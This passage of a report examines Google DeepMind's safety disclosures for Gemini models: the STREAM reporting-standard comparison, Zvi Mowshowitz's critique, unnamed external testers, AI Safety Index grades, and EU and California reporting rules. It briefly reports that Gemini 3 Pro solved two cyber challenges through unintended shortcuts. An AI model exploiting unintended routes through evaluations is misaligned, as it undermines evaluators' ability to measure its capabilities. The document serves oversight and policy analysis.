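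The reviewers used STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin, Reed, Righetti and others had proposed in August. It has 28 criteria. Some cover the test itself, including the number of questions, how evaluators graded the answers, and what prompts and tools the model had. Others cover the interpretation of results, including how humans score on the same test and which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Not every criterion applies to every test. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs no human graders.

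For each test, the researchers judged whether the company had met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Google's report did worst, at least partly meeting no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any one test. Anthropic reached 11 of 23 on its best-documented test, while OpenAI reached 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

These counts give a missing question total the same weight as a missing explanation of the verdict, so they are only a rough guide to a report's usefulness. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test, which show how much the score might vary by chance. But it left out human scores on that test, which the other two companies gave.

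Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

The comparison with human experts on the virology test favors Gemini, because the experts had to identify every correct option while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% on the harder one. The easier version therefore raised both models' scores and hid o3's improvement over o1.

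Even with this caveat, the added scores are probably the most useful outside contribution on CBRN. They show that Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored too high for these tests to rule out danger, months before Google disclosed a CBRN alert for Deep Think. Google's verdict on 2.5 Pro therefore depended almost entirely on the open-ended questions and the external testing, which readers were less able to examine.

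Reed and colleagues found seven criteria that none of the three companies satisfied even partly. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it got the best performance out of the model, or specific conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion. For these conditions, they suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, rather than a rigid rule, and revise it as the science improves. Google could do this for the CBRN alert by stating, for instance, roughly how many bottleneck steps a model would have to help a novice complete.

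The comparison has limits, which it mostly acknowledges. Applying the criteria involves judgement. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, but for lack of time only one initially assessed Google's report, and then all three discussed it. The analysts also invited each company's safety team to comment. STREAM measures the quality of the reporting rather than of the tests, so a careless but thoroughly documented evaluation could score well.

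The STREAM standard also excludes red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Google named red-teaming as one of the two main reasons for the CBRN alert on Deep Think, so readers would have learned little about why that alert happened even from a report with a perfect STREAM score.

### Which details are too dangerous to publish

Google's main defence for withholding CBRN details is that they could help an attacker. This is clearly right for some details, but Google has also left out others that the defence doesn't cover. For example, human scores on the virology test and LAB-Bench were already public, so Google could have repeated them at no risk. For more sensitive material, Reed and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a test question without the name of the pathogen, as OpenAI has done. It could also show the full details to an independent organisation, which would then confirm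 publicly that the testing followed good practice. Under STREAM, a company still gets credit for a detail it omits for security reasons if an outside group vouches for it.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for Google to withhold the score that triggers an alert than to withhold how it prompts its models during tests. The prompting methods may be valuable to a competitor, but the score is not obviously valuable.

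### Mowshowitz on the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro documents

Google published more about Gemini 3 Pro than about its predecessors, including a separate framework report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises "more essential information" than earlier cards. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review for thezvi, found the framework report "highly frustrating to read" and complained that Google repeatedly withholds key information or makes it hard to understand.

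His complaint is mainly about disclosure. He does not think Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem or that releasing it was a mistake, and he accepts Google's verdict on machine learning research. But he believes the model probably gives cyberattackers substantial uplift and that Google is understating this. A model can help attackers substantially without enabling severe harm, so these views are compatible. He bases his view of the uplift on the jump in solved challenges and on Anthropic's recent reports of real attacks that used AI. Those reports concern a different company's model, so they are only indirect evidence about Gemini.

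He also objects that Google used its new cyber challenges to reassure readers without showing the challenges. Gemini 3 Pro solved two old challenges through unintended shortcuts, which he considers more troubling than normal solutions, and he thinks Google missed this. He has a point, because much of hacking is finding a way in that the designers overlooked.

He is bothered by the lack of a baseline in the tests of manipulation, a risk that Google added to its framework in version 3. Google reported odds ratios of 3.44 and 3.57 for how much more the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour than a set of flashcards did, but not how often the flashcards worked. The baseline matters because an odds ratio of 3.5 raises a success rate of 1% to about 3.4%, but a success rate of 50% to about 78%. Deep Think's CBRN results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

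Some of the information Mowshowitz wanted has since been published. He asked why Google cited a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 without giving its results. Google did not run the trial, so it may not have been free to release them in November. Hong and colleagues published the full results in February 2026. Mowshowitz also complained that Google described tests of its safeguards but not how the safeguards performed. Google's later report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on their performance.

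In between, Google DeepMind published less, giving only short summaries of the framework results in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. Mowshowitz was glad that the company had run the tests and reported something, but he considered brief summaries unacceptable for a model that might be among the most capable in the world, and a poor precedent. The shorter account is understandable where the verdicts matched those on Gemini 3 Pro, as most did. It is harder to justify for cyber, because the model had become more capable while already above the alert threshold.

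Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro leaves out, among other things, how far the model got in each of the 13 new cyber challenges. The company therefore overstates what the report contains when it says on its frontier safety web page that readers can see "the full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports.

### Testers without names

Google has described its external testing in more detail over time, but it often doesn't name the testers. The Gemini 3 Pro report refers to "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell whether one group or several tested a given risk.

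Naming the testers would let readers judge their expertise and possible conflicts of interest, since Google pays some of them. It would also let journalists and other researchers ask them whether Google's summary is fair. Some groups that work on weapons may prefer to stay anonymous for security reasons, but that can't explain all the omissions, because in August 2025 Google gave TIME three names it had left out of its reports.

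Naming the testers would not be enough to make the assessment independent, however, because Google chooses them, summarizes their findings and decides whether those findings affect the verdict. Mowshowitz's objection that there were no reports from the testers themselves is therefore more important than the missing names. Even a one-page statement from a tester, with the dangerous details removed, would give readers an account that Google had not written.

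### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI companies in a series of reports. A panel of AI academics and governance experts assigns the grades based on public material and companies' survey answers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) gave Google DeepMind a C− overall, with a score of 1.76, placing it third behind Anthropic (2.64) and OpenAI (2.10). The company received a C− for risk assessment, a D+ for its safety framework and a B for sharing information. One reviewer had very low confidence that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm, which is the purpose of an alert threshold.

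The index's B reflects the company's openness in general, while the poor result in the STREAM comparison reflects only the handful of tests that Reed and colleagues looked at in one report. Some general transparency ratings are even less relevant to the alerts. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, scores whether Google discloses the sources of its training data.

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again took the top three places, with a C+ or a C. The panel could not consider Gemini 3 Pro because the index's evidence stops at 8 November.

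The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C in the next edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, compared with 2.66 for Anthropic and 2.28 for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

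Google DeepMind's score rose by a quarter of a point in a year, which is too small a change to mean much when a panel is making broad judgements. Its third-place ranking has been more stable. The grades are a reasonable guide to how Google compares with other developers, but they can't show whether Google was right about a particular CCL because the panel did not retest any models.

### What the law now requires

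Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul were voluntary, and nobody could penalise the company for breaking them. Both 2025 alerts came before binding duties applied. The European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, the day after Google launched Deep Think. It gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

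Google has signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The table compares the code's main reporting duties for the most capable models with those that SB 53 places on large developers.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | The public |
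| Deadline | When the model goes on the EU market, with up to 15 working days' delay if the office gets an interim report | Before or at deployment |
| What the company must explain | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and when that reasoning would no longer hold | A summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results |
| External testing | Available reports from the testers, or a justification for having none | The extent to which third parties took part |
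| What it may leave out | From the public summary, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, with a justification |

Under either set of rules, Google would face consequences for repeating the five-week gap of spring 2025. In California, a company can't easily avoid the deadline by calling a release experimental. SB 53 exempts access that is primarily for developing or evaluating a model, but a rollout to hundreds of millions of people would fit that exemption poorly.

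The EU code comes closer to what Stein-Perlman and Reed et al. asked for, since it requires a company to state when its reasoning would stop being valid and to include sample inputs and outputs from its tests. But the full report goes to regulators, so the public may learn no more than before. That is sensible for dangerous details, provided the AI Office has enough experts to examine them.

SB 53 gives the public more information, though in less depth. A developer can comply by publishing a summary, and the law does not require it to disclose the score that triggers an alert. But large developers must publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their safety frameworks. That requirement would have been useful in September 2025, when Google dropped the cyber autonomy level without explaining why. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for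 Google.

California's law, SB 53, also treats CBRN and cyber risks differently. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. For cyberattacks, it covers models that carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, but it doesn't clearly cover models that help a human attacker. Google's cyber alerts concern that kind of help, so SB 53 may not require Google to report the next alert. The EU code does cover models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
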